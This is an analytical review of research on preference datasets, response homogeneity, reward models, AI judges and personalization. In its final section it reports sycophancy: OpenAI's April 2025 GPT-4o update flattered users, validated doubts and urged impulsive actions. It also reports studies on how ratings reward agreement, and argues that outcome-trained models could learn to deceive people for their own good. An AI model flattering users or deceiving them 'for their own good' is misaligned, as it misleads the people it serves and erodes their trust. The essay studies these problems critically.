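The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "Who were the Normans?", and showed each person 20 of them. Each prompt came with four short answers. One was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers chose the other three by hand from answers that Llama had written to express different values. Two were at opposite ends of a value dimension and the third was balanced.

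For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel found in the World Values Survey:

- Traditional or secular-rational: an emphasis on religion, family and authority, or on reason and openness to social change.
- Survival or self-expression: an emphasis on economic and physical security, or on individual autonomy and diversity.

The researchers scored each answer a person chose as 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expression, 0.5 if balanced and 0 if traditional or survival, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. Most people were near the middle, but every country had many people towards each end. The countries hardly differed, which the researchers think may be because the prompts were mostly about everyday, non-political topics.

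Next, 21 models answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular or more self-expressive than the balanced one. In English, almost every model leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers match only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% scored lower than every model on at least one dimension. The 41% is therefore a share of people, not the rate at which models gave the preferred answer.

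The figure probably overstates the mismatch. GPT-4o had to pick the more secular of two answers, and could call a tie only if it judged them equally secular. A model whose answers were slightly more secular than the balanced answer on every prompt would therefore get the maximum score of 1, while people who chose the balanced answer would get 0.5.

Each person's score is also based on very few choices. The main analysis leaves out every choice of Llama's ordinary answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time. Each American saw 20 prompts, of which about 14 concerned the two dimensions. Only five or six of those would count, or about three per dimension. If people picked at random among the three remaining answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the spread between people could therefore be due to chance, and some people score below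 the lowest-scoring model partly by chance.

### Why more randomness doesn't help

The stronger evidence comes from the models' answers. The researchers had each model answer every prompt four times, because preference datasets rarely offer more than four candidates. On average, the four answers included at least one on the traditional side for only 15% of prompts, and at least one on the survival side for 30%.

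Dataset builders usually try to vary the answers by raising a model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. But different words can express the same values, and the tests at several temperatures showed no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values expressed in the answers.

If a model gives a traditional answer with probability *p*, the chance that four independent answers include at least one is

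1 − (1 − *p*)⁴.

When *p* is 4%, this comes to 15%. Reaching 60% would take 23 answers, far more than most people would want to read. Adding other models doesn't help much if their *p* is similarly low.

Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in view, so it can avoid repeating them. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction doesn't mention religion or security, the share of prompts with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, which still left many prompts without one or the other.

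They also tested how the choice of candidate answers affects what a model can learn. They collected answers to PRISM prompts in three ways, had GPT-4o pick the answer in each set that best expressed a given value, and trained Llama models on those choices. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with direct preference optimization. Each percentage is how often GPT-4o rated the trained model as expressing the value better than the original did, so 50% means no change.

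| Value | One model, sampled four times | PRISM's own answers, from 21 models | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

This is good evidence that the candidate answers matter, because the prompts, the judge and the training method were the same each time. Answers from one model asked for variety were more useful than answers from 21 models that weren't. But when the researchers put ten examples in the prompt instead of training the model, the smaller Llama learned survival values slightly better from PRISM's original answers.

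GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn GPT-4o's idea of each value, not that people would like the outcome. It also tests only values, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not yet shown a benefit for other kinds of preference. Asking for diverse values may not help reveal whether someone likes jokes or short paragraphs.

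### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Each comparison is a choice among four answers, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of a conversation, three answers came from a prompt asking for diverse values and the fourth was Llama's ordinary answer. In later turns, all four were deliberately varied.

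The dataset has two features that most others lack. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same text. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to check whether a person's preferences hold across prompts. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. The quality checks covered inattention and poor explanations but did not include repeated judgments, so they don't measure test-retest consistency.

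Llama 3.3 70B wrote every answer, so the answers vary only as much as one model's do when it is asked for diversity. The annotators were also more educated than the researchers had wanted, and all of them needed some English because the instructions were in English.

### How similar different models' answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that language models, even those built by different companies, give very similar answers to open-ended prompts of all kinds.

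Infinity-Chat is a set of 26,070 open-ended prompts drawn from WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. The selection started with the 37,426 prompts to GPT-4 that were in English, non-toxic and between 15 and 200 characters long. GPT-4o then filtered out greetings and gibberish, reworded unclear prompts, and separated those with one suitable answer from those with several, which were kept as the open-ended set. As a check, three people judged each of 100 prompts, and at least two of the three considered the prompt open-ended in 89 cases.

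Jiang and colleagues had more than 70 models answer 100 of the prompts 50 times each. They converted the answers into embeddings and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated prompts scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some answers shared phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

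Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated prompts are too easy a baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and some vocabulary. A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. They identified such pairs in two ways, which gave typical similarities of 0.70 and 0.72.

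Between 20% and 32% of these pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of repetition. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs passed that level, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. So some of the repetition is real, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied than models' answers. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and a model that does it constantly may only be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from crowdworkers for comparison, but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

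They also disputed the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*. The paper says that answers to a request for a metaphor about time form two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. They had a language model label the metaphor in each answer. In the original data, 90% of answers mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, with many other metaphors making up the rest. In 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, 81% mentioned a river. This corrects the description, but the answers still vary little, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

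### Whether prompting is enough

Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that developers would have to change how they train models to get more variety, partly because the special sampling method had done little. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method does not show whether prompting would work. They tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, including one that asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the variety of the embeddings.

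The effect on ideas was less clear. Among answers that a language model could assign to one idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance. The rewordings also made many more answers impossible to classify, and nobody checked whether the answers were still good.

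Meta's results are better evidence for prompting, because particular kinds of answer that had been missing became more common. Benchmark builders can write the prompt themselves, so they don't need to wait for developers to train models differently.

### Similar meaning in different forms

Embedding similarity combines several kinds of resemblance in one number. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, published in November 2026, separates them with 25 measures. Its authors collected answers from 18 models to 279 Infinity-Chat prompts, after removing any instructions about style. For each measure, they compared the average distance between answers from different models with two reference points:

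Similarity = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

The result is 1 when two models' answers differ no more than two answers from the same model do, and 0 when they differ as much as answers picked at random from all the prompts and models.

| Feature of the answers | Similarity between models |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning, from embeddings | 0.91 |
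| Information, matched sentence by sentence | 0.81 |
| Use of lists | 0.70 |
| Length | 0.43 |
| Overlap in exact wording | 0.34 |
| Use of headings | 0.24 |
| Opening phrases | 0.12 |

So models tend to say similar things in different ways. The 0.91 is partly due to the easy baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized, since randomly chosen answers are mostly about different subjects. Embeddings are also a fairly rough guide to how similar people find two answers. In a test on 90 pairs, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings of similar meaning, compared with 0.61 for the sentence-by-sentence measure. Embedding similarity was almost unrelated to ratings of similar form.

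The researchers also compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The embeddings of different models' answers moved 10% closer together, but their sentence-level information moved about 10% further apart. Sampling one model repeatedly has therefore become a worse way to get varied answers, and sampling several models may have become a slightly better one.

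### One answer from each leading model

Many benchmarks collect one answer from each of several leading models, as PersonalLLM does with eight models. This makes the answers similar in quality, but they may also be similar in content. Among the newer answers about time that used only one metaphor, 85% chose a river. If eight models each had an independent 85% chance of choosing a river, all eight would choose it 27% of the time, and a typical set would contain only one answer with a different metaphor, though answers on most topics should be less uniform.

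People can still disagree about answers with similar content. Length and format were the two most common causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, and models differ a lot in both. But if all eight answers send the traveller to the Colosseum, the food lover can only vote for the one with the nicest layout. A benchmark built from such answers may describe someone's taste in presentation quite well but miss what information they wanted. Adjusting for style, as Arena does, would then remove some of the few differences that people could vote on.

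How serious this is depends on the benchmark's purpose. A leaderboard is supposed to compare models as they are. If no model offers a religious reply to a grieving person, it's accurate to report that none of them suits religious users better than the others. But this wouldn't show that all users want the same thing. Some of the agreement used to support a single ranking, including the broad agreement between HUMAINE's age groups, could exist because the models' answers are too similar to reveal people's differences.

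A narrow range of candidate answers is a bigger problem for a reward model or a test of personalization, because both are supposed to capture what people want, including answers that current models rarely give by default.

### When contrasting answers exaggerate disagreement

Deliberately varied answers can mislead in the opposite direction. In Meta's survey, the ordinary Llama answer did very well against the three hand-picked ones:

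| Country | How often people chose the ordinary answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Random choice would have produced a figure of 25%. So Americans usually chose none of the three answers that the researchers had picked to represent different values. The main results exclude these choices. That is reasonable for testing whether some people want traditional answers when the options are evenly balanced, but it removes most of the American evidence that an ordinary answer was good enough.

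People who chose the ordinary answer may still care about values. Llama's ordinary answer was usually secular or self-expressive, so people with those values often had two suitable options. When Zhang and colleagues added these choices back, people's scores moved towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular values. A substantial group in every country still favoured survival values.

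The researchers also had Llama write answers to each prompt along four value dimensions, and chose between these partly by how clearly distinct the answers were. The survey therefore doesn't measure how often people disagree in ordinary use. Participants were also judging answers to other people's questions, and someone who is actually grieving might care much more, or care about different things.

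Most everyday requests may offer less to disagree about. GPT-4o labelled only 2.3% of Infinity-Chat's prompts as value-laden and 2.5% as controversial, while 58% asked for creative writing. These labels probably miss some relevant cases, since a request for help talking to one's mother could easily be labelled personal advice instead. A benchmark made mostly of value-laden or controversial prompts would overstate how often users' values conflict. Community Alignment has some of this problem because it asked annotators to raise topics that mattered to them or reflected their values, such as religion or politics.

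Answers written to express a particular value can also be worse. One of the study's prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" When asked for diverse values, Llama wrote one reply that began "As someone who values productivity, I have to ask" and another that suggested meditation. A person who just wanted to chat might reject both for being preachy, whatever they think of productivity or meditation. Researchers should check that people find all the answers acceptable before treating their choices as evidence about values.

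A benchmark could report results for two kinds of answer set. The first would contain ordinary answers to a representative sample of prompts, to measure how much people disagree about the answers models currently give. The second would offer an ordinary answer alongside contrasting ones, to measure whether a sizeable group prefers answers that models rarely give. If 90% of people chose the ordinary answer in the second set, this would suggest that a small minority has different preferences, rather than that disagreement is widespread.

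People can also supply the missing answers. Before the main survey, Meta's researchers ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each country. Participants who disliked all the answers to a prompt could describe the one they wanted, and everyone wrote their own preferred answers to four more prompts. The researchers used these responses to decide which values to concentrate on in the larger survey. This method is slower than collecting votes, but it doesn't rely on a model to produce the answers people want.

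## Whether reward models and AI judges recognize more than one good answer

Software now makes most of the choices that preference data was meant to capture. During training, a reward model scores huge numbers of answers that nobody reads, and during evaluation an AI judge often picks the winner. If the reward model always favours detailed answers, the chatbot learns to write long answers for everyone. If the AI judge has the same bias, this shows up as an improvement on the benchmark.

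*PEBS* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on pooled ratings may match no individual rater. Such a model could still be useful if its scores showed when people were likely to disagree.

### Decisive scores on divided questions

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give two answers closer scores when people are divided between them. They trained several models from Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 new pairs of answers. They trained one to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings, using labels that combined several raters' scores.

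| What the human raters thought | Average gap between the two predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Most called it a tie | 0.86 |
| They favoured different answers | 1.22 |
| Some strongly favoured each answer | 1.34 |
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 1.57 |

When some raters strongly favoured each answer, the model's scores for the two answers were only slightly closer together than when nobody objected. Training on every individual rating didn't solve this, though in principle it should help, because a 60 to 40 split calls for a small gap between the scores. But with only a few ratings per pair, the model has to learn from the text alone which answers will divide people, which is probably hard.

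Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. These models were better at telling pairs of answers that people disagreed about from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Zhang and colleagues also found that AI judges consistently pick a winner when people are split, which can unfairly penalize a chatbot that responds to a vague request by asking what the user meant.

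AI judges match people better when people agree with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a judge giving one of two labels matched the winning human label 93% of the time when all five raters agreed, 80% when three or four did, and about 76% when only two did. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a label with two votes out of five is an unreliable reference.

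When people disagree on a question, a fairer target for a judge is the full spread of human ratings. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) measures how well judges predict this spread on 14 benchmarks. An unadjusted judge had an average error of 0.989. A standard calibration method, which corrects the judge's output using a sample of human ratings, reduced the error to 0.495, and the paper's own method reduced it to 0.466. So a fairly simple correction removes about half of the error, but it requires collecting human ratings first.

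### Human ratings in Infinity-Chat

Infinity-Chat has unusually many human ratings per item, which allows a direct comparison. Jiang and colleagues took 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5, for 18,750 ratings. They also collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers, for 12,500 judgments. The 2,296 raters were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, mostly from the US, the UK and Canada.

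The study compared average human ratings with scores from six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench and from two AI judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus (a smaller model trained for judging). It ran each judge with two sets of instructions. A correlation of 1 would mean that a scorer put all 750 answers in the same order as people did. The reward models averaged 0.33, ranging from 0.08 to 0.46, and the AI judges averaged 0.31. Measuring how predictable each answer's wording was to an ordinary language model gave an average of 0.36, slightly higher than both.

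These figures are low partly because they come from comparing scores across prompts. Reward models learn from differences between two answers to the same prompt, so the usual training doesn't make a score of 3 on a poem comparable to a score of 3 on an advert. The 500 pairs avoid this problem because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. But the six reward models did worse on these pairs, with an average correlation of about 0.20 between their score gaps and people's preferences.

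Jiang and colleagues then repeated the analysis on answers that people had rated about equally. They report that agreement drops significantly, but the size of the drop depends on how they chose the answers:

| Answers compared | Reward models | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| The most similar 40% within each prompt | 0.28 to 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| The most similar 40% across all prompts | 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

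Developers use these scorers to choose between answers to one prompt, and the middle row is closer to that use. In that row, the reward models lose little or nothing, but the AI judges lose about a quarter.

The correlation would fall somewhat even if the scorers were just as good at judging similar answers. A correlation depends on how much the ratings vary, and selecting similar answers reduces that variation. If a scorer's correlation with people's ratings is 0.33, cutting the spread of those ratings by 40% lowers it to about 0.21 under standard assumptions. Chance also accounts for more of the remaining differences, since each average comes from only 25 people.

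More fundamentally, correlation is poorly suited to showing whether scorers recognize that several answers are equally good, which is what Jiang and colleagues want to know. If the answers really are equally good, any differences in their average ratings are sampling error, and an ideal scorer's correlation with those differences would be zero. A low correlation could therefore mean that the scorer correctly treats the answers as equals, or that it strongly favours one of them for no good reason. The size of the gap between its scores would distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues measured this gap, and the Ties prompts in RewardBench 2 test it.

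The results for disputed answers are even less certain. On the 30 answers with the most disagreement, the reward models' correlation with human ratings was −0.07 by one measure of disagreement and 0.38 by another. With only 30 answers, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.2 in either direction. These data are good evidence that the scorers agree only weakly with average human ratings of open-ended answers, but only weak evidence that disagreement makes this worse.

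### RMGAP and changing the right answer

A more direct approach is to change what the user wants and see whether the scorer changes its choice. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a benchmark of 1,097 items on this principle. The items cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each one, they:

1. Took a prompt from an existing dataset, such as a request to define armed robbery.
2. Chose four contrasting styles, which vary in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and organization, and had language models write an answer in each.
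3. Showed all four answers to a language model, which wrote a new prompt for each answer, describing a situation where that answer would be the best choice.
4. Added two paraphrases of each new prompt, making 12 prompts per item.

In one version of the armed robbery item, someone preparing legal documents asks for a precise definition, and the right answer is short and formal. In another, someone needs to explain the crime to teenagers at a community workshop, and the right answer is long and chatty.

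In this design, each of the four answers is right for exactly one of the four needs, so a scorer that always ranks the answers in the same order, such as by general quality, will pick the right one 25% of the time. A scorer can beat 25% only by responding to what the user asks for.

| Scorer | Picks the right answer of four | Prefers it to one alternative | Gives the same ranking for all three phrasings |
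|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed order | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, a reward model | 49.2% | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 49.3% | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 46.8% | 67.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each from 1 to 10 | 34.6% | 58.1% | 40.0% |

Zhou and Li tested 24 scorers, counting a language model more than once if they used it in different ways. A general-purpose language model scored highest, at 49.27%. The best dedicated reward model scored almost as high, though it is much smaller. It did best on chat, at 56%, and worst on reasoning, at 42%, where correct answers leave less room for differences in style.

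The ranking method's consistency is very low, but the measure is strict, since all three phrasings must produce the same order for all four answers, including the three wrong ones. Zhou and Li also shuffled the answers before each ranking, so some of the changes in order may come from the answers' positions in the list rather than the wording of the prompt. When answers are scored from 1 to 10 instead, a tie for first place counts as a failure, which probably explains why one small model got only 9.6%, far below chance.

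It's hard to know how close to 100% a good scorer should get, because two of the four answers may sometimes suit a request about equally well. Language models also wrote the prompts and answers and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random 20% of the items. Testing people on the same choices would give a more meaningful ceiling. Zhou and Li acknowledge that they have not tested whether a higher score leads to a better chatbot after training.

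Even so, getting half the answers wrong is a poor result when the user has described their need in the prompt. This seems fixable, because Jia and colleagues' customizable reward model followed written preferences well, though it had only two answers to choose from.

### Personalized RewardBench and individual needs

*Personalized RewardBench* contains 2,830 pairs of answers that differ in whether they address what a particular person needs. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that links each question to the user's earlier posts and to a list of about five things the user wanted the answer to cover. Each question comes from a different user, and the topics are arts, lifestyle and society. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it.

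Five people then scored the answers from 1 to 5, with each person taking a different part of the dataset. When they objected to an answer, Gemini rewrote it. The final averages across all three topics were:

| Quality | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.97 | 4.65 |
| Relevance | 4.98 | 4.55 |
| Helpfulness | 4.94 | 4.41 |
| Fit to the user's list | 4.89 | 1.46 |

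The two answers differ mostly in how well they fit the user, as intended. But the chosen answer also scores 0.3 to 0.5 points higher on everything else, which is enough for a scorer to do better than chance without any information about the user.

The main results depend on this, because the scorers did not see the user's earlier posts. Gemini 3 Flash did best, choosing correctly 72.4% of the time on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. It had also written every answer, which may have helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67% and 74%. InternLM2, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, did slightly better than Claude on lifestyle and society.

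The main results barely measure personalization, because a scorer that knows nothing about the user can't personalize. The researchers nevertheless describe 75.94% as a sign that current reward models struggle with it. Without any information about the user, the scorers did surprisingly well. The researchers attribute this to personal lists often including things most people would want, such as practical advice or a constructive tone.

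The researchers also checked whether style revealed the right answer. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of" chose correctly 61% to 65% of the time, so style carries some information. However, that classifier had trained on other pairs from the benchmark. When the researchers paraphrased all the answers, six reward models' accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points, which suggests that the models relied mostly on content.

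The benchmark would be more convincing if it used RMGAP's symmetric design. Two people with different needs could ask the same question, and the scorer would compare the same two answers for both, with each answer right for one of them. A scorer without information about the user would then get exactly 50%, and any higher accuracy would have to come from using that information.

### Predicting results in use

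A reward-model benchmark is most valuable if it predicts which reward model will lead to the best answers in practice. *Personalized RewardBench* tested this with six reward models. In one test, a very small language model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the reward model selected one. In the other, the small model was trained on the reward model's scores. A larger language model then graded the final answers against the user's list.

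The correlation between a reward model's rank on the benchmark and its rank in use was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. Both are higher than 0.14, the best figure for an earlier benchmark built from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. But six models are far too few to draw conclusions from. A random ranking would reach at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

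The researchers respond that they measured each model's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points, using around a thousand pairs per topic. That makes the benchmark scores fairly precise, but it doesn't increase the number of reward models being compared.

The results for individual reward models are also mixed. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 scored highest on the benchmark and did best in both tests, but a smaller version of InternLM2 scored lowest on the benchmark and still came second in both tests.

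### Stated and inferred preferences

These tests mix two abilities, applying preferences that users have stated and inferring ones they haven't. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit preferences, which users specify directly, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour or context. A traveller who writes "I'd like to see Roman ruins" has given the scorer a preference to apply. If the traveller just asks what to do in Italy, but asked about Roman emperors last month, the scorer has to infer the interest in Roman history.

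Users can express preferences more or less explicitly. *Towards Natural Personalization* includes preferences that users state during a conversation, imply through a metaphor or rhetorical question, or reveal through experiences they describe over several sessions. RMGAP's prompts come close to stating the preference. They describe a need without naming the style, so the scorer must still infer that teenagers at a workshop would want informal language.

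*Personalized RewardBench* also tested scorers with different information about the user, which allows a comparison between the two abilities. When Gemini 3 Flash was given the list of what the user wanted, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. This version of the task is easy because Gemini had written the answers by following or avoiding that same list. But the result shows that the answers in each pair differ clearly enough for a scorer to pick the better one when it has the list.

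When scorers instead saw ten of the user's earlier posts, they were less accurate than with no added information. The researchers then trained a separate model to predict a list of the user's needs from the posts and the current question. Scorers that saw this list regained the lost accuracy and often did slightly better than with no added information.

Training reward models to use a user profile gave inconsistent results. Across five methods, three topics and two sizes of Llama model, adding the profile improved accuracy in 17 of 30 comparisons. None of the trained models was as accurate as Gemini was without a profile.

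Other studies suggest that the kind of information a judge gets about a person matters. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. AI judges then saw one to eight of a person's past judgments and predicted that person's other choices. Seeing these examples raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a judge with none. The biggest gains came when the examples included the person's spoken explanations, while records of how the person had used the screen often made predictions worse.

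The 9.9-point gain is the best result among many combinations of judge, number of examples and type of information, so a typical gain would be smaller. Some of the 9.9 points may also come from the judge learning how often a person says "neutral", which is a stable habit but not a preference about answers.

By contrast, *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* found no benefit from a large amount of context. Four AI judges predicted whether a user of a research tool would like an output, given six examples and the same research papers and other material that the users saw. The judges did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

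### A poor scorer or missing information

An ordinary reward model receives no information about the user. If a historian and a food lover ask the same question about Italy and want opposite answers, the model must be wrong about one of them, however good it is.

Low scores therefore need different explanations on the two benchmarks. In RMGAP, the prompt contains the relevant need, but the reward model often fails to use it. In the main results of *Personalized RewardBench*, the reward model isn't given that information, so the results show only that general judgment gets about three-quarters of these pairs right. They can't show whether a model is bad at inferring preferences.

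To find the cause, researchers could run a scorer on the same pairs under four conditions: with no added information, with the user's history, with another user's history, and with a plain statement of what the user wants. If the plain statement doesn't help, the scorer can't follow preferences. If the statement helps but the user's history doesn't, the scorer may be bad at inferring preferences from it, or the history may not contain that information. If another user's history helps as much as the user's own, the improvement isn't specific to that user.

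A few people could also read the ten earlier posts and guess which answer the user would prefer. Someone's old questions about films may not reveal what kind of answer they want to a question about a difficult manager. If careful readers can't tell either, a better reward model is unlikely to solve the problem, and it would make more sense to ask the user.

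## How far a good model should adapt to its user

Asking users what they want helps only if a good model should give it to them. A traveller who wants to see Roman ruins loses nothing when a model recommends them, but someone who wants to hear that a doomed business plan is brilliant may be worse off with the answer they would rate highest. PersonalLLM aims for whichever answer each user values most, and its formula has no exception for such cases.

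Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Harmful requests raise a similar problem, because an answer can satisfy the user and hurt somebody else.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and started restoring the earlier version the next day.

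The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including some to memory and to the use of feedback. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to the reward signals it uses in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good.

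OpenAI pooled many people's ratings of GPT-4o and gave everyone the same model, so feedback can reward flattery even without personalization. Scoring each user separately would not have helped if most users liked the flattery when they rated it. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the flattery to putting too much weight on short-term feedback.

That statement also says that one default can't capture every preference of 500 million weekly users, and it promises more control, such as a choice of personalities. This is a reasonable response to differences in taste, but it doesn't do much about flattery, because few people would deliberately choose a flattering personality, even though many might give a flattering answer a thumbs-up. Both accounts come from the company responsible, and neither gives figures for how much each change contributed.

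### How much people reward agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined whether human votes favour agreement in general. They took three sets of human comparisons and had an AI judge score how far each answer agreed with the user's claims.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
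|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference for agreement is harmless, because users are often right. The more worrying cases are moral or interpersonal claims that the judge considered invalid. For these claims, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, while people in Community Alignment preferred it 2 points less often.

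Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the setting matters, since Arena voters pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may have been thinking more about values. Which model wrote the answers could also matter. One Llama model wrote all of Community Alignment's answers, whereas a winning answer on Arena may be both more agreeable and from a better model.

An AI judge's instructions can add to the pressure on a model to agree with its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness, and had Claude write grading instructions for them without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded answers that validate the user's views. A small Llama model trained on the judge's scores agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the instructions emphasized these values and 36.9% when they emphasized the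 opposite. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

### The case for a fixed floor

The most direct argument against following users' preferences is in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, by Kazeev and Phan (2026). They accept that averaging people's ratings already takes a side on whose values count, but they don't think that representing everyone's preferences is the solution. They would hold every model to four standards:

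- Competence: advice should work, judged by results such as a patient's health.
- Factual accuracy: claims should match reality, judged by measures such as forecasting scores.
- Honesty: a model should not say what its own probabilities indicate is false, or leave things out to win approval.
- Lawfulness: a model should not fabricate evidence, help with bribes or otherwise undermine predictable rules.

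Competence is the goal, and the other three limit how a model may pursue it. For example, a model may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. Kazeev and Phan make honesty a limit because lies can be useful. Exaggerated confidence in a treatment can help a patient stick to it, so a model trained only on results might learn to deceive people for their own good.

Kazeev and Phan base much of their case on a gap between what people say they want and what they reward. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but they tend to give higher ratings to answers that feel right. Developers already treat sycophancy as a defect even though ratings encourage it. Kazeev and Phan conclude that the field already overrides some preferences and should say so openly.

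They also argue that many of the preferences a floor would exclude are common. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of the people surveyed said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable. A model that faithfully represented such views would have to help people act on them. Some of their other figures are weaker evidence. For example, 68% of Europeans in one survey agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but someone can believe that bribery works and still hate it.

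### Who sets the floor

Critics of a fixed floor can reply that taste in style, emphasis and values may vary above it, and that whoever sets the floor has preferences too. Kazeev and Phan agree with the first point. They would let a model adapt its language and formality, and its recommendations where neither side is plainly correct, such as when choosing between economic growth and conservation. They expect most everyday disagreements to be like this.

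On the second point, they admit that their standards come from a particular tradition, but argue that none of them depends on popularity. Accuracy depends on reality, competence on results, honesty on the model's own probabilities, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably.

This defence is convincing for accuracy, since people's survey answers don't change what antibiotics do. It is harder to make for competence, because someone has to choose which results count. Educational advice, for example, might aim for higher earnings or more autonomy. Kazeev and Phan leave that choice to the user, so competence still depends on preferences.

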